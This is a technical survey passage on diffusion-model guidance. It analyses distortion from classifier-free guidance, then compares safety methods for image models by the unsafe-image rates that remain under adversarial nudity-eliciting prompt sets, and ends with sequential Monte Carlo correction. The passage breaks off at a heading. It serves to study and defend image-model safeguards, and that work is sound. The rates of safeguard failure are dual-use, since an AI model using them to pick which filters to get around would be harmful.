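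For a hard constraint, the difference between the two scores is ∇log h, the correction that steers samples into S. The penalty then grows with the total steering along the path, so the more steering an allowed output needs, the rarer guidance above scale 1 makes it. This is consistent with the crowding at the far edge, because the outcome stays uncertain for longer on paths that end near the other class, and those paths need more steering. At γ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the error disappears.

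The formula describes the error but does not remove it, because each output has its own path integral. Jiang and Ma use it to design a time-varying scale that gives less weight to the noisiest steps. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, this schedule reduced oversaturated colours and gave a better trade-off between diversity and fidelity at high scales.

A similar bias appears in masked diffusion, where a text starts with every token hidden and the model reveals the tokens step by step. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, solve this case for one and two tokens, assuming perfect networks. With one token, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. With two, it generally does not. For a hard constraint, their result reduces to giving each allowed pair (a, b) a probability proportional to

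p_S(a, b) · [h(a)^(γ−1) + h(b)^(γ−1)],

where h(a) is the chance that the pair is allowed given only its first token, and h(b) is the same for its second.

Suppose the base model produces the allowed pairs "red red" and "blue blue" with probability 0.1 each, and the forbidden pairs "blue green" and "green blue" with probability 0.4 each. Conditioning gives each allowed pair a probability of one half. A text with "red" in either place is always allowed, so h = 1. With "blue" in either place, h is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. At γ = 3 the brackets are 1 + 1 = 2 for "red red" and 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for "blue blue". The share of "blue blue" in the outputs therefore falls from 50% to about 4%, because "blue" also appears in the forbidden pairs.

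He and colleagues find that guidance has no effect at any scale if the allowed and forbidden texts share no tokens at either position. In the continuous case, by contrast, guidance still produces crowding when the classes are separate. In language, though, allowed and forbidden texts usually share most of their vocabulary.

### Does the distortion survive in large models?

Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that the distortion vanishes in high dimensions. They study two Gaussian clusters whose centres move further apart as the number of dimensions d grows. In the first phase of generation, the sample has not settled on a cluster, and guidance pushes it toward the wanted one. In the second phase, it has settled, and the other cluster is so improbable that the conditional and unconditional scores match and the guidance term vanishes. The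 cluster's details form in this second phase, so they are correctly distributed. In simulations with 10,000 samples and a scale of up to 16, the overshoot was clear at d = 2 and practically absent at d = 200.

The result depends more on separation than on dimension. In the model, guidance acts only along the line between the two centres. Each cluster has standard deviation 1 and its centre lies √d from the midpoint, which is 1.4 standard deviations at d = 2 and 14 at d = 200. Photographs of zebras and of goldfish may be comparably far apart, but a threshold constraint can separate two almost identical images, one with just enough red and the other with just too little, so the scores can differ almost to the end of generation. Pavasovic and colleagues also find that at finite dimension the samples still have too large a mean and too small a variance, which is consistent with the lower diversity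 that practitioners observe.

With many classes, the distortion also depends on where a class lies among the others. *Angle Domain Guidance* shows that crowding at the edge occurs only for "surface classes", which lie on the outside of the arrangement. Chidambaram and colleagues study two classes on a line, so both are surface classes.

Pfrommer and colleagues instead represent the unconditional distribution by one broad Gaussian, because unconditional image models are usually poor, and the conditional distribution by several clusters around the Gaussian's centre. They find that guidance multiplies each cluster's offset from the centre by γ. It also makes outputs close to the one generated from a starting noise of exactly zero more likely. In their one-dimensional example, the conditional distribution has clusters at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1. At γ = 3, their formula puts half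 of the samples more than about 8.1 from the centre, where the conditional distribution has almost no probability. The tilted distribution that guidance is meant to sample from would have clusters near −9 and 9, so it is also far from the conditional distribution when the unconditional model is this crude.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent image model. They chose prompts whose unguided images split almost evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated images from 512 starting noises at each guidance scale. As the scale rose, the type that matched the zero-noise image took a growing share, though some diversity remained even at high scales, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes that the clusters and the unconditional distribution have the same covariance, which Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic.

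Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, measure what the guided sampler loses by not sampling from the tilted distribution. They define alignment as the average log-probability that the model's implicit classifier gives to the condition, and they measure the KL divergence from the conditional distribution. They prove that no distribution with the same KL divergence as the tilted distribution has greater alignment. For the class "zebra" in DiT-XL/2, an image model trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, the guided sampler's divergence was larger than the minimum possible for its alignment at every scale they tested. On FLUX.2, at the recommended scale of 6.25, images of corgis in space all showed the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Without extrapolation, the images varied widely in layout, light and pose.

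### The case for using guidance anyway

People use guidance because it produces better images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that DiT-XL/2's Fréchet inception distance (FID) falls from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at a guidance scale of 1.5. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score means they are closer. A little guidance can improve the score because the network's own conditional distribution is imperfect.

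Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two ways guidance could help. It might distort the true distribution toward what people like, such as images with a single clear subject, or it might keep samples in regions where the network is accurate. They think it probably does both. Neither effect requires the output to match a particular distribution, and people may even prefer the guided images to real ones. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) likewise describes guidance scales above 1 as meant to produce visually convincing samples, not exact conditional ones.

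Backour and colleagues question whether guidance helps mainly by strengthening the condition. They trained a small ImageNet model and applied guidance to one noise range at a time. At high noise, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions was almost entirely information about the label, and guidance made FID worse. At lower noise, where the model's errors were larger than this difference, guidance improved FID by 4 to 10%. Extrapolating away from a weaker version of the same model also improves images, even though both versions receive the same condition.

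Their explanation is that a network that predicts the average of all plausible originals makes predictions that vary less than real images do, and extrapolation restores the missing variance. This applies to single-step predictions, and the finished samples can still become less diverse. From this they derive a rule that calculates the guidance scale without tuning. The rule gives 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the published scale is 7.5. Across eleven models for images, video, audio and other data, it ranks the scales in nearly the same order as the published values. However, guidance at the published scales makes the individual predictions less accurate. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised the error at every step, by up to a factor of four.

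People also seem to prefer a higher guidance scale than the one that best matches the data. For the same model, FID is lowest at a scale of 1.6, but raters in an informal study preferred images made at 4.14, the value given by the variance rule. That preference is a good reason to use the higher scale to make one good picture of a zebra, but it does not help a planner who needs rare scenarios in the right proportions.

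## Does a safety guidance term sample from the safe part of the distribution?

Safety methods for image models usually use negative guidance to push samples away from an unwanted concept c, such as nudity, so S is the set of images without c. A simple formula gives the push that would make the samples follow p_S exactly. Current methods either don't use this formula or replace its main component with a tuned number.

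### Negative prompting

Text-to-image models handle negation badly. As Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, point out, Stable Diffusion almost always draws a moustache when a prompt asks for a gentleman without one. Users therefore put "a mustache" in a separate negative prompt, and the sampler subtracts the guidance that this prompt would normally add. With a constant scale λ, the score becomes

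∇log p_t(x) − λ · [∇log p_t(x | c) − ∇log p_t(x)].

The bracket equals ∇log p_t(c | x), so this is classifier-free guidance with γ = −λ. At a single noise level, the guided score is the score of a density proportional to p(x)/p(c | x)^λ, which Koulischer and colleagues take as the implied target.

Under that target, an image's weight grows without limit as p(c | x) approaches 0. At λ = 1, an image with p(c | x) = 0.001 receives ten times the weight of an image with p(c | x) = 0.01, although both almost certainly lack the concept. An image that certainly contains the concept still has a weight of 1. The correct weight is 1 − p(c | x), which gives these three images 0.999, 0.99 and 0.

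Because the weight has no upper limit, the target may not be a probability distribution at all. If the base model has variance 2, as in the earlier Gaussian example, and the unwanted outputs have variance 1 and the same mean, then at λ = 1 the implied density is constant over the whole real line and cannot integrate to one. A real sampler still returns samples because it follows noised scores. With γ = −1, the earlier formula for the deterministic sampler gives a normal distribution with variance 4 that peaks at the centre of the unwanted outputs.

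The correct distribution of the remaining outputs depends on how common the unwanted ones are. If the unwanted outputs make up half of the base model's outputs, the rest have variance 3, with a dip in density at the centre. If they make up 1%, the rest have variance 2.01. Negative prompting gives a variance of 4 in both cases.

The push is also strongest in the wrong places. In another earlier example, the data are −1 and +1 with equal chance, only +1 is allowed, and the noise has standard deviation 1:

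| Noisy sample x | Chance of ending at −1 | Negative prompting, λ = 1 | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

Negative prompting barely moves a sample that is about to become forbidden but pushes hard on one that is already safe. Koulischer and colleagues found the same pattern with three data points in a plane. When they used negative prompting to remove one cluster from a one-dimensional distribution, it completely failed to reproduce the remaining clusters. They caution that such a clear failure may not carry over to images, where negative prompting has proved useful.

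### Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced a scale that adapts to the image. It describes its aim as a balance between removing all inappropriate content and changing the image as little as possible. The sampler compares two noise predictions at each pixel of the model's compressed image: a for the user's prompt and b for a fixed list of unsafe concepts. In the notation of Koulischer and colleagues, the scale at that pixel is

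λ₀ · min(1, m · |a − b|) if a − b is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Safety guidance acts mainly where the prompt and the unsafe concepts lead to similar predictions. A momentum term sustains the guidance where it has pushed in the same direction for several steps.

The formula sets the scale to zero when the two predictions agree perfectly, even though perfect agreement suggests that the model is drawing exactly the unsafe concept. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, argue that the weight should instead grow as the sample becomes more likely to be unsafe. With the multiplier m = 100 and threshold 0.04 that Koulischer and colleagues used, the scale reaches its maximum at a difference of 0.01, so the rule works mostly as an on-off switch.

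Safe Latent Diffusion also leaves the guidance off during a warm-up period. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) explains that safety guidance in the first steps can move the sample to a very different kind of image and reduce its quality. Neither the switch nor the warm-up comes from a target distribution, so there is none to check the output against.

SAFREE, a later method, mainly changes the prompt. According to Kim and colleagues, it finds the tokens related to unsafe concepts, moves their numerical representations away from a predefined toxic region, and then runs ordinary guidance with the edited prompt. It therefore targets the model's distribution for a different prompt. That distribution can still include unsafe images, and it need not preserve the original prompt's relative probabilities among safe images.

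### The exact weight

The correct guidance term follows from treating the base model as a mixture, with a fraction ρ of its outputs coming from the safe distribution and 1 − ρ from the unsafe one. Because noise is added to each sample independently, noising the mixture gives a mixture of the noised safe and unsafe distributions with the same weights. The exact formula therefore avoids the problem with tilting by powers, which does not commute with noising.

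Let D(x) be the base model's denoiser, the average of all originals that could have produced the noisy image x. A fraction h of those originals is safe, where h is the success probability. The overall average therefore splits into

D(x) = h · D_safe(x) + (1 − h) · D_unsafe(x).

Solving for the safe denoiser gives

D_safe(x) = D(x) + [(1 − h)/h] · [D(x) − D_unsafe(x)].

This has the form of negative guidance, but with (1 − h)/h, the odds that the sample is unsafe, in place of the constant λ. When the probability of an unsafe outcome is 1%, 50% or 99%, the weight is 0.01, 1 or 99. In the table above, the odds at the three points are 54.6, 1 and 0.018, and multiplying the negative-prompting column by these odds gives the exact column.

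Kim and colleagues prove this identity for denoisers, and Koulischer and colleagues derive the equivalent score form by differentiating log(1 − p_t(c | x)). Both forms equal the h-transform. If the terms are exact and the starting noise has the right distribution, the sampler draws from p_S. The same argument works for any noising process, including one that masks text tokens.

The identity is useful because one of its two ingredients, D_unsafe, requires only a model or examples of what to avoid. This suits safety work, where a developer can often collect a few hundred unsafe images but cannot list all the safe ones. The other ingredient, the odds, is a function of h, so the identity does not make h easier to find.

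The formula is also sensitive to small errors. When the chance of an unsafe outcome is 99%, D and D_unsafe differ by only 1% of the gap between the safe and unsafe predictions, and the formula multiplies this difference by a weight of 99. This causes no problem if the networks are exact, but the weight also multiplies any error in a real D_unsafe by 99, so an error of 1% of the gap can double the push or cancel it.

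### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Koulischer and colleagues estimate the odds while the image forms. Their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, needs two models: the base model and one that generates only the unwanted class. Each predicts where the next denoising step should land. After the step, the sampler updates its estimate of the probability of the unwanted class by Bayes' rule:

log p(c | new x) = log p(c | old x) − (1/(2σ²)) · (‖new x − μ_c‖² − ‖new x − μ‖²).

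Here μ_c is the unwanted-class model's prediction, μ is the base model's, and σ² is the variance of the step. The probability rises if the sample lands closer to μ_c than to μ, and falls if it lands closer to μ. For example, if the bracket equals 4σ², the probability falls to about 14% of its previous value. The sampler already computes both predictions for guidance, so the estimate adds little computation.

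In the one-dimensional test, the method gave the same result as guidance toward the wanted clusters when it used exact odds and a scale of 1. The estimated odds closely followed the exact odds on average over 100,000 unguided samples.

The image experiments depart from the exact formula. They multiply the evidence from each step by a "temperature" of 0.2 or 0.25, clamp the probability between fixed limits, and in some cases add a small constant that raises it. They also multiply the odds by a scale of around 5. The starting probability is a setting too, and it differs from the class's share of the data. Each class makes up 10% of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, but the experiments started from 1%. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten roughly equal classes, they started from 25%.

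The class-removal tests come closer than most safety experiments to checking the distribution. Exact conditioning would remove one class and leave the other nine equally common. Koulischer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between this ideal and the class proportions of the generated images. Among settings that almost eliminated the unwanted class, Dynamic Negative Guidance came closer to the ideal than negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion for all four CIFAR10 classes they tested. This measure does not cover the variety of images within each class.

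They also ran a small test on Stable Diffusion with five prompts. When the prompt described an English breakfast, both methods could remove the eggs and sausages. When the negative prompt was an unrelated skyline, the dynamic weight fell to zero and left the picture almost unchanged, while ordinary negative prompting altered it. The identity no longer holds exactly in this setting, because it needs a prediction for English breakfasts that contain eggs and the negative prompt supplies one for eggs in general.

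### What the Safe Denoiser gives up

The Safe Denoiser of Kim and colleagues replaces the second model with a set of images. For nudity, they used 515 unsafe images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each step, D_unsafe is an average of these images, weighted toward those most compatible with the current noisy sample. The average would be exact if the 515 images were the whole unsafe distribution.

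The odds require a larger compromise. Their numerator measures how compatible the sample is with unsafe images, and their denominator does the same for safe images. Computing the denominator would mean comparing the sample with billions of training images at every step. Kim and colleagues therefore drop it and use

weight = η · (average similarity between the sample and the unsafe examples),

where η is a constant that they tune. The similarity is a kernel, a bell-shaped function of distance that never exceeds 1. With SAFREE they set η to 0.33, so by this definition the weight cannot exceed 0.33. The exact odds pass that value once the chance of an unsafe outcome reaches 25%.

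Without the denominator, the weight can be just as large for a sample that many safe images explain equally well as for one that only unsafe images could explain. In the text-to-image version, Kim and colleagues also set the weight to zero below a threshold and apply it only at the noisiest 22% of the time steps. They found that corrections at the end of sampling reduced image quality, because the averaged example images act as noise while the model fills in details.

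The text-to-image version also corrects only the unconditional denoiser, then adds the usual guidance toward the prompt. But the odds of an unsafe image depend heavily on the prompt. They may be 0.01 for a landscape and 24 for an adversarial prompt that produces unsafe images 96% of the time. Even a perfect correction of the unconditional model would therefore not give p_S for a particular prompt.

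In a two-dimensional example from Kim and colleagues, some samples still fell in the unsafe region when the guidance term had half its exact weight. With the exact weight, the samples avoided that region and covered the whole safe area. With twice the exact weight, they also avoided safe points near the unsafe ones.

In Kim and colleagues' image experiments, the Safe Denoiser removed too little in one test and too much in another. The first test used a model of human faces that produced female faces 64.0% of the time. When the Safe Denoiser was given 1,000 female faces as examples to avoid, the share fell to 55.6%. Exact conditioning would bring it to 0, apart from mistakes by the classifier that labels the images. In the second test, an ImageNet model had to avoid Chihuahuas. The classifier no longer recognised any, even when the model was asked for them. But the classifier's accuracy on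 images of the other 999 classes fell from 76% to 14%, whereas exact conditioning would have left those classes almost unchanged.

The method's advantage is that it needs no training and slows generation very little. A developer can change what it avoids by changing the example images. On one consumer graphics card, it increased the time per image from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds, while SAFREE alone took 4.22 seconds.

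### Newer methods with other aims

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, start from a repulsive force instead of a target distribution. They measure how far the current sample is from a set of unsafe images with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions based on average similarities, and push the sample in the direction that increases it. With a bell-shaped kernel, the push is proportional to

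(average similarity to the unsafe images) · (sample − weighted average of the unsafe images).

This is the Safe Denoiser's push, up to a scale factor, when the sample is the model's predicted clean image. The derivation doesn't use the odds, so it gives no reason to expect that the samples come from p_S.

Safety-Guided Flow proves that enough guidance before a deadline brings the sample inside the safe region by a chosen margin, and that the same amount of guidance has more effect when applied earlier. Guidance can stop at the deadline if the base model never takes the sample out of the safe region afterward.

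The theorem assumes that near the boundary of the safe region, the repulsive force always points sufficiently inward. It also assumes that the base model's own movement across the boundary shrinks to zero at least in proportion to the distance from it. The paper calls this second assumption strong. It rules out much of the problem, because if it holds, even the unguided model cannot carry a safe sample across the boundary.

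In a two-dimensional test, the paper measured the squared Wasserstein distance to the true safe distribution. The distance was 1.009 with guidance at every step and 0.937 when guidance stopped early. On adversarial prompts, guidance in the first 20% to 40% of the process also left the fewest unsafe images, even when all the schedules used the same total amount of guidance.

This seems to contradict the warm-up in Safe Latent Diffusion, which turns guidance off at that stage. But early guidance is both effective and disruptive because the image's large-scale features are still undecided. The exact formula suggests that the right schedule depends on the prompt. At the start, the noisy sample contains almost no information about the final image, so the odds are (1 − ρ)/ρ. The weight should therefore begin at 0.01 for a prompt with ρ = 0.99, which is close to a warm-up, and at 24 for one with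 ρ = 0.04.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, reject using the odds because small errors in the probability have a large effect when it is near 1. They add that "everything except nudity" is not a coherent class that a text-to-image model can represent. Both objections concern estimating the odds. The identity still holds for any test that divides images into safe and unsafe.

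Their alternative is a score for how strongly the concept is present. It needs no separate classifier, because it uses noise predictions that the model can already make. Apart from a weight for each noise level, the score at one step is

‖ε(prompt) − ε(blank)‖² − ‖ε(prompt) − ε(concept)‖²,

where ε is the model's noise prediction. The score is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the unconditional one and close to the one for the unwanted concept. The full version combines the current step with the average over earlier steps.

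If the score is below a threshold τ, the method leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that brings the score down to τ. This change is proportional in size to the excess over τ, so it cannot explode as the odds can. Choi and colleagues then multiply the change by a factor above 1, because this removed the concept more reliably.

Conditioning on safety makes the smallest change to the whole distribution that excludes unsafe samples. Concept Removal Guidance instead makes the smallest change to each noise prediction, which does not generally produce the conditional distribution. It therefore aims only to keep a score under a ceiling, and Choi and colleagues call that score a surrogate signal, not a definitive measure of harm.

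*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) moves further from a probabilistic target and states no target distribution. At each step, it measures how well a possible correction matches the evidence of unsafe content and how much it would disturb the rest of the prompt. Fixed thresholds on these two measurements determine whether it suppresses the content strongly, applies a milder correction, or leaves the underlying safety method unchanged.

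### How many unsafe images remain

Most of these papers test their methods on MMA-Diffusion, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts that elicit nudity. An image counts as unsafe if NudeNet, an automatic detector, gives nudity a probability above 0.6. The table lists the share of unsafe images for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Safe Denoiser, Safety-Guided Flow and Decoupled Safety Control papers use the same test protocol, while Choi and colleagues used their own.

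| Method | Target distribution | Shared protocol | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Base model | 0.962 | 0.949 |
| Negative prompting | p(x)/p(c given x)^λ, if it exists | – | 0.453 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | None | 0.881 | 0.885 to 0.945 |
| SAFREE | Base model with an edited prompt | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | p_S, if the odds are exact | – | 0.139 |
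| Safe Denoiser | p_S, if the odds are exact | 0.633 | – |
| Safe Denoiser with SAFREE | None for the combination | 0.469 | – |
| Safety-Guided Flow with SAFREE | None | 0.423 | – |
| Safety-Guided Flow with Safe Latent Diffusion | None | 0.297 | – |
| Concept Removal Guidance | None | – | 0.164 |
| Decoupled Safety Control with SAFREE | None | 0.167 | – |

None of these methods provides a support guarantee, and even the best one produces about one unsafe image in seven. Methods with a better theoretical target also do not reliably produce fewer unsafe images. Plain negative prompting beats both Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE. Dynamic Negative Guidance does slightly better than Concept Removal Guidance here, but much worse on P4D, another adversarial set, where its rate is 0.225 compared with 0.026 for Concept Removal Guidance.

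Ordinary prompts provide a rough test of whether a method samples from p_S. Almost all of their images are already safe, so p_S is almost identical to the base model's distribution, and an exact method would change very little. Choi and colleagues compared each method's images for 1,000 everyday captions with those of the unguarded base model. The FID between the two sets was 36.05 for Concept Removal Guidance, 51.74 for negative prompting and 55.97 for Dynamic Negative Guidance. By this measure, Concept Removal Guidance changes ordinary images least, although it has no target distribution, and Dynamic Negative Guidance changes them most, although it is derived from the exact formula. The exact odds would be tiny for these prompts, so the changes made by Dynamic Negative Guidance probably come from its estimated odds and extra scale.

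The detector may make some methods look safer than they are. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that binary detectors often count a collapsed, meaningless image as safe. They retested several methods using a vision-language model, which could also label an image as a partial violation or as irrelevant to the prompt. Its labels matched human raters' labels 93% of the time for sexual content.

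On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, this judge classified 63.8% of unguarded images as full violations, compared with 20.2% with SAFREE. Adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE raised the rate to 23.7%, while adding Safety-Guided Flow lowered it to 18.6%. With 1,000 prompts, differences this small could be partly chance. Kil and colleagues also used a deterministic sampler, whereas the original tests used a stochastic one. Still, adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE did not produce the large benefit previously measured with NudeNet. The weakest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion had a full-violation rate of 73.0%, higher than with no protection.

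Kil and colleagues' own method had a rate of 15.4%. It finds the unsafe regions of an image and steers them toward a chosen replacement, such as a clothed person. This can produce a more useful image than repulsion alone, but it favours particular safe images, so it does not target p_S either.

Rejection sampling could provide the missing comparison with p_S. If all the prompts were equally difficult, an unsafe rate of 0.962 would mean about 26 draws, or 84 seconds, for each image that passes NudeNet. A reference set of 1,000 images would then take about a day on one graphics card, though prompts that almost never yield a safe image would take much longer.

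By the same arithmetic, guidance that takes little compute is useful for reducing the number of retries. With SAFREE and the Safe Denoiser together, about 53% of images pass the detector, so testing each image and retrying would take 1.9 draws on average, or about 8 seconds. The accepted images would still occur in the guided sampler's relative proportions, not the original model's.

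## How does sequential Monte Carlo correct a guided diffusion sampler?

A guided sampler produces outputs in the wrong proportions. Discarding the outputs that violate the constraint does not correct those proportions, but weighting the outputs can. If a sampler draws an output twice as often as it should, giving each copy half the weight cancels the excess. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies such weights throughout generation. It still uses guidance to find promising samples, and the weights correct the errors that guidance introduces.

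The correct weight for a finished image is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the guided sampler. Both probabilities are intractable, because a vast number of denoising paths lead to the same image. A single step is much easier. When the sampler adds fresh noise, the next sample follows a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, so the probability of any particular move is a simple formula. SMC therefore weights the steps. Let p be the base model's step, q the guided step, and ĥ any estimate of the success probability h. With K particles, the algorithm is:

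1. Draw K particles of pure noise and give each the weight ĥ(x).
2. Resample: draw K particles from the current ones, with replacement, each with a chance proportional to its weight.
3. Propose: move each particle one step with the guided sampler.
4. Weight each particle by [p(new | old) / q(new | old)] · [ĥ(new) / ĥ(old)], and return to step 2 until the samples are finished.

The first ratio cancels the effect of guidance on the proportions. The second favours particles that have become more likely to end in S.

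### One resampling step with four particles

Suppose that two denoising steps remain and four particles are all at 0. Without guidance, each step adds a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. S contains every final value above 2, so h is 0.079 at the start. Guidance shifts the mean of the next step from 0 to 2, which is too far because exact conditioning would shift it to 1.32.

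| Particle | New position | p/q | h at new position | Weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.368 | 0.309 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.500 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.018 | 0.841 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

D has the best chance of success but the smallest weight, because the guided sampler was 55 times as likely as the base model to put a particle there. Each particle's expected number of copies is four times its share of the total weight. One possible draw is two copies of A, one of B and one of C. The two copies of A then separate, because each gets different noise in the next step.

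The four new positions average 1.88. Weighting them lowers the average to 1.44, much closer to the exact value of 1.32, and with more particles it would converge to that value.

### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler

The example uses the true h, but a real sampler has only an estimate, ĥ. Errors in ĥ at intermediate steps do not change the target, because every intermediate ĥ cancels in the product of the weights along a complete path, just as h did in the corrected token sampler. The product leaves only the last ĥ and the ratio of the base model's path probability to the guided sampler's. If the last ĥ is the true test, equal to 1 inside S and 0 outside, the weighted paths follow the base model conditioned on S. The initial weight also corrects the starting noise, which the algorithms of Guo and colleagues draw from a slightly wrong distribution.

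Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, built the Twisted Diffusion Sampler on this cancellation. As ĥ they use the shortcut of testing the single predicted clean sample, and they also use its gradient for guidance:

new x = old x + σ² · [score(old x) + ∇log ĥ(old x)] + noise,

where σ² is the variance of the base model's step. The weight is the one in step 4 above. With one particle, resampling does nothing and the method reduces to ordinary gradient guidance. If ĥ and the guided steps were exact, all the weights would be equal and one particle would be enough. The worse the shortcut, the more particles the correction needs.

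Wu and colleagues prove that as the number of particles grows, the weighted share that lies in any given set of outputs converges to that set's conditional probability. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- The final ĥ equals the true test.
- The first ĥ and the ratios between successive values of ĥ are positive and bounded.
- The gradient of log ĥ is bounded. They call this the strongest assumption, since the network's prediction can change sharply near the end of generation.
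- The guided step has a slightly larger variance than the base step. Their experiments use equal variances, and they think that the result probably does not need this condition.

The theorem does not require ĥ to be accurate at intermediate steps or the score network to be perfect. The limit is the conditional distribution of the base model as run, including the effects of its network errors and number of steps. SMC therefore targets p_S exactly, but it does not bring p closer to the real data.

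In two-dimensional tests with known answers, the sequential Monte Carlo sampler's mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of particles, so using 100 times as many particles cut the typical error to a tenth. Plain guidance had a substantial error that did not shrink with more samples. On handwritten digits, a classifier assigned nearly all the sampler's outputs to the requested class at K = 64. One of the researchers inspected 64 sixes generated by plain guidance and judged only 31 of them good.

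Raising the classifier's probability to a power changes the target to a tilted distribution. An exponent of 10 improved the classifier's scores but lowered the human's. At K = 64, every tested exponent above 1 reduced the human-rated accuracy. Once the sampler follows its target closely, sharpening the target seems to produce images that score well with the classifier but look less like digits.

The largest experiment was in protein design, where the task was to build a stable protein around a given functional fragment. With eight particles and a base model not trained for this task, the sampler had a higher success rate than RFdiffusion, a model trained for it, on 11 of 24 problems. RFdiffusion did better on another 11, and neither method succeeded on the other two. The sampler did better mainly on small proteins. The likelihood was again raised to a power, here 2, so the target was a tilted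 distribution.

### Hard constraints and rare events

A yes-or-no constraint breaks the second assumption, because the test can return zero. In the earlier example, both outcomes, −1 and +1, satisfy the constraint, but the shortcut applies the test to their mean, 0, and returns ĥ = 0. A particle with weight zero disappears, and no later weight can bring it back. A sampler for hard constraints therefore needs an estimate that stays positive until the end.

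Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, supply one for events of the form "a measured quantity φ(x) is at least τ". In place of the hard test, they guide the particles with the smooth function

Φ((φ(x) − τ)/δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ sets the width of the transition. The function equals one half at the threshold and never reaches zero. To extend it to noisy samples, they average it over a bell curve around the predicted clean sample. When a sample is finished, they divide its weight by the smooth function and multiply it by 1 or 0 according to the hard test. This removes every trace of the smoothing from the target.

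The weights need no extra network evaluations. Write r for log ĥ, ε for the random noise drawn in the step, and ζ for a number that depends on the step size. Then

log weight = r(new) − r(old) − ½ζ²|∇r(old)|² − ζ · ∇r(old) · ε.

The last two terms are the logarithm of p/q, and the guided step has already computed everything in them.

The final hard test guarantees that every finished sample with a positive weight lies in S, whatever the number of particles K. If no particle passes, the sampler must return nothing. The distribution of the weighted samples is guaranteed to converge to p_S only as K increases, so it may differ from p_S at finite K. Subedi and colleagues also prove that the average final weight is an unbiased estimate of ρ at every K, however poor the guidance, though the estimate is more precise when the guidance is close to the h-transform.

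The test used a climate emulator, a diffusion model that generates monthly weather maps with much less computation than a physical simulation. The set S contained Julys in the Pacific Northwest that were both extremely hot and extremely dry. About ten million unguided samples provided the reference probabilities.

| Reference probability | Estimate divided by reference | Speed-up over unguided sampling |
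|---|---|---|
| 0.00314 | 0.97 | 9 times |
| 0.000212 | 0.99 | 47 times |
| 0.0000139 | 1.04 | 1,413 times |

Each run used 1,024 particles. With the same number of unguided samples, about one run in 70 would contain a hot and dry July at the rarest level. The method also reproduced how strongly heat and drought go together. In the reference samples, the rarest combination was 1,384 times as likely as it would be if the two were independent, and the method's estimate was within about 6% of this.

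These are probabilities under the emulator. Subedi and colleagues note that their estimates are affected by the emulator's score errors and by taking finitely many steps. In tests with a known distribution, the error from finite steps grew as the event became rarer.

### Better estimates of h

The limit does not depend on ĥ, but the results at an affordable number of particles do. Gleich and Schmidler therefore replace the shortcut in the weights with an average over completed samples. To keep the cost down, they use multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that combines many cheap simulations with a few accurate ones:

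E[finest test result] = E[coarsest test result] + sum of E[finer result − coarser result].

The first term comes from several completions with large steps, which take little compute. Each correction comes from a few pairs of completions, one coarse and one fine, that share the same random noise. The shared noise usually makes the two finish close together, so a few pairs are enough to estimate the average difference.

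For CIFAR10 images, the method used 16 particles and resampled at four of 100 steps. At each of these four steps, it ran five coarse completions per particle, then two pairs at the next level and one pair at the finest. An estimate built from differences can be negative, which is invalid for a probability, so Gleich and Schmidler clip it to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping introduces a small bias, but they found it was rarely necessary.

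A comparison on photographs of faces isolates the effect of better weights. Gleich and Schmidler's sampler and the Twisted Diffusion Sampler used the same kind of guidance and 16 particles each to generate faces matching a requested age group and gender. Average accuracy on the two attributes was 85.7% with Gleich and Schmidler's new weights and 56.4% with the Twisted Diffusion Sampler's shortcut. On ImageNet, the new weights raised the success rate of an existing guidance method from 20.2% to 58.3%.

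Much of SMC's gain on ImageNet comes from having several attempts. Gleich and Schmidler also gave the guidance method the same running time as SMC and counted a run as successful if at least one image had the right class. Guidance then succeeded in 67.7% of runs and SMC in 61.3%, although SMC did better on the two classes where guidance succeeded least often. Retrying guidance may therefore be the better choice for a user who wants a single image of a given class, such as a zebra, but neither success rate measures whether the accepted images occur in the right proportions.

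### Steering with any reward

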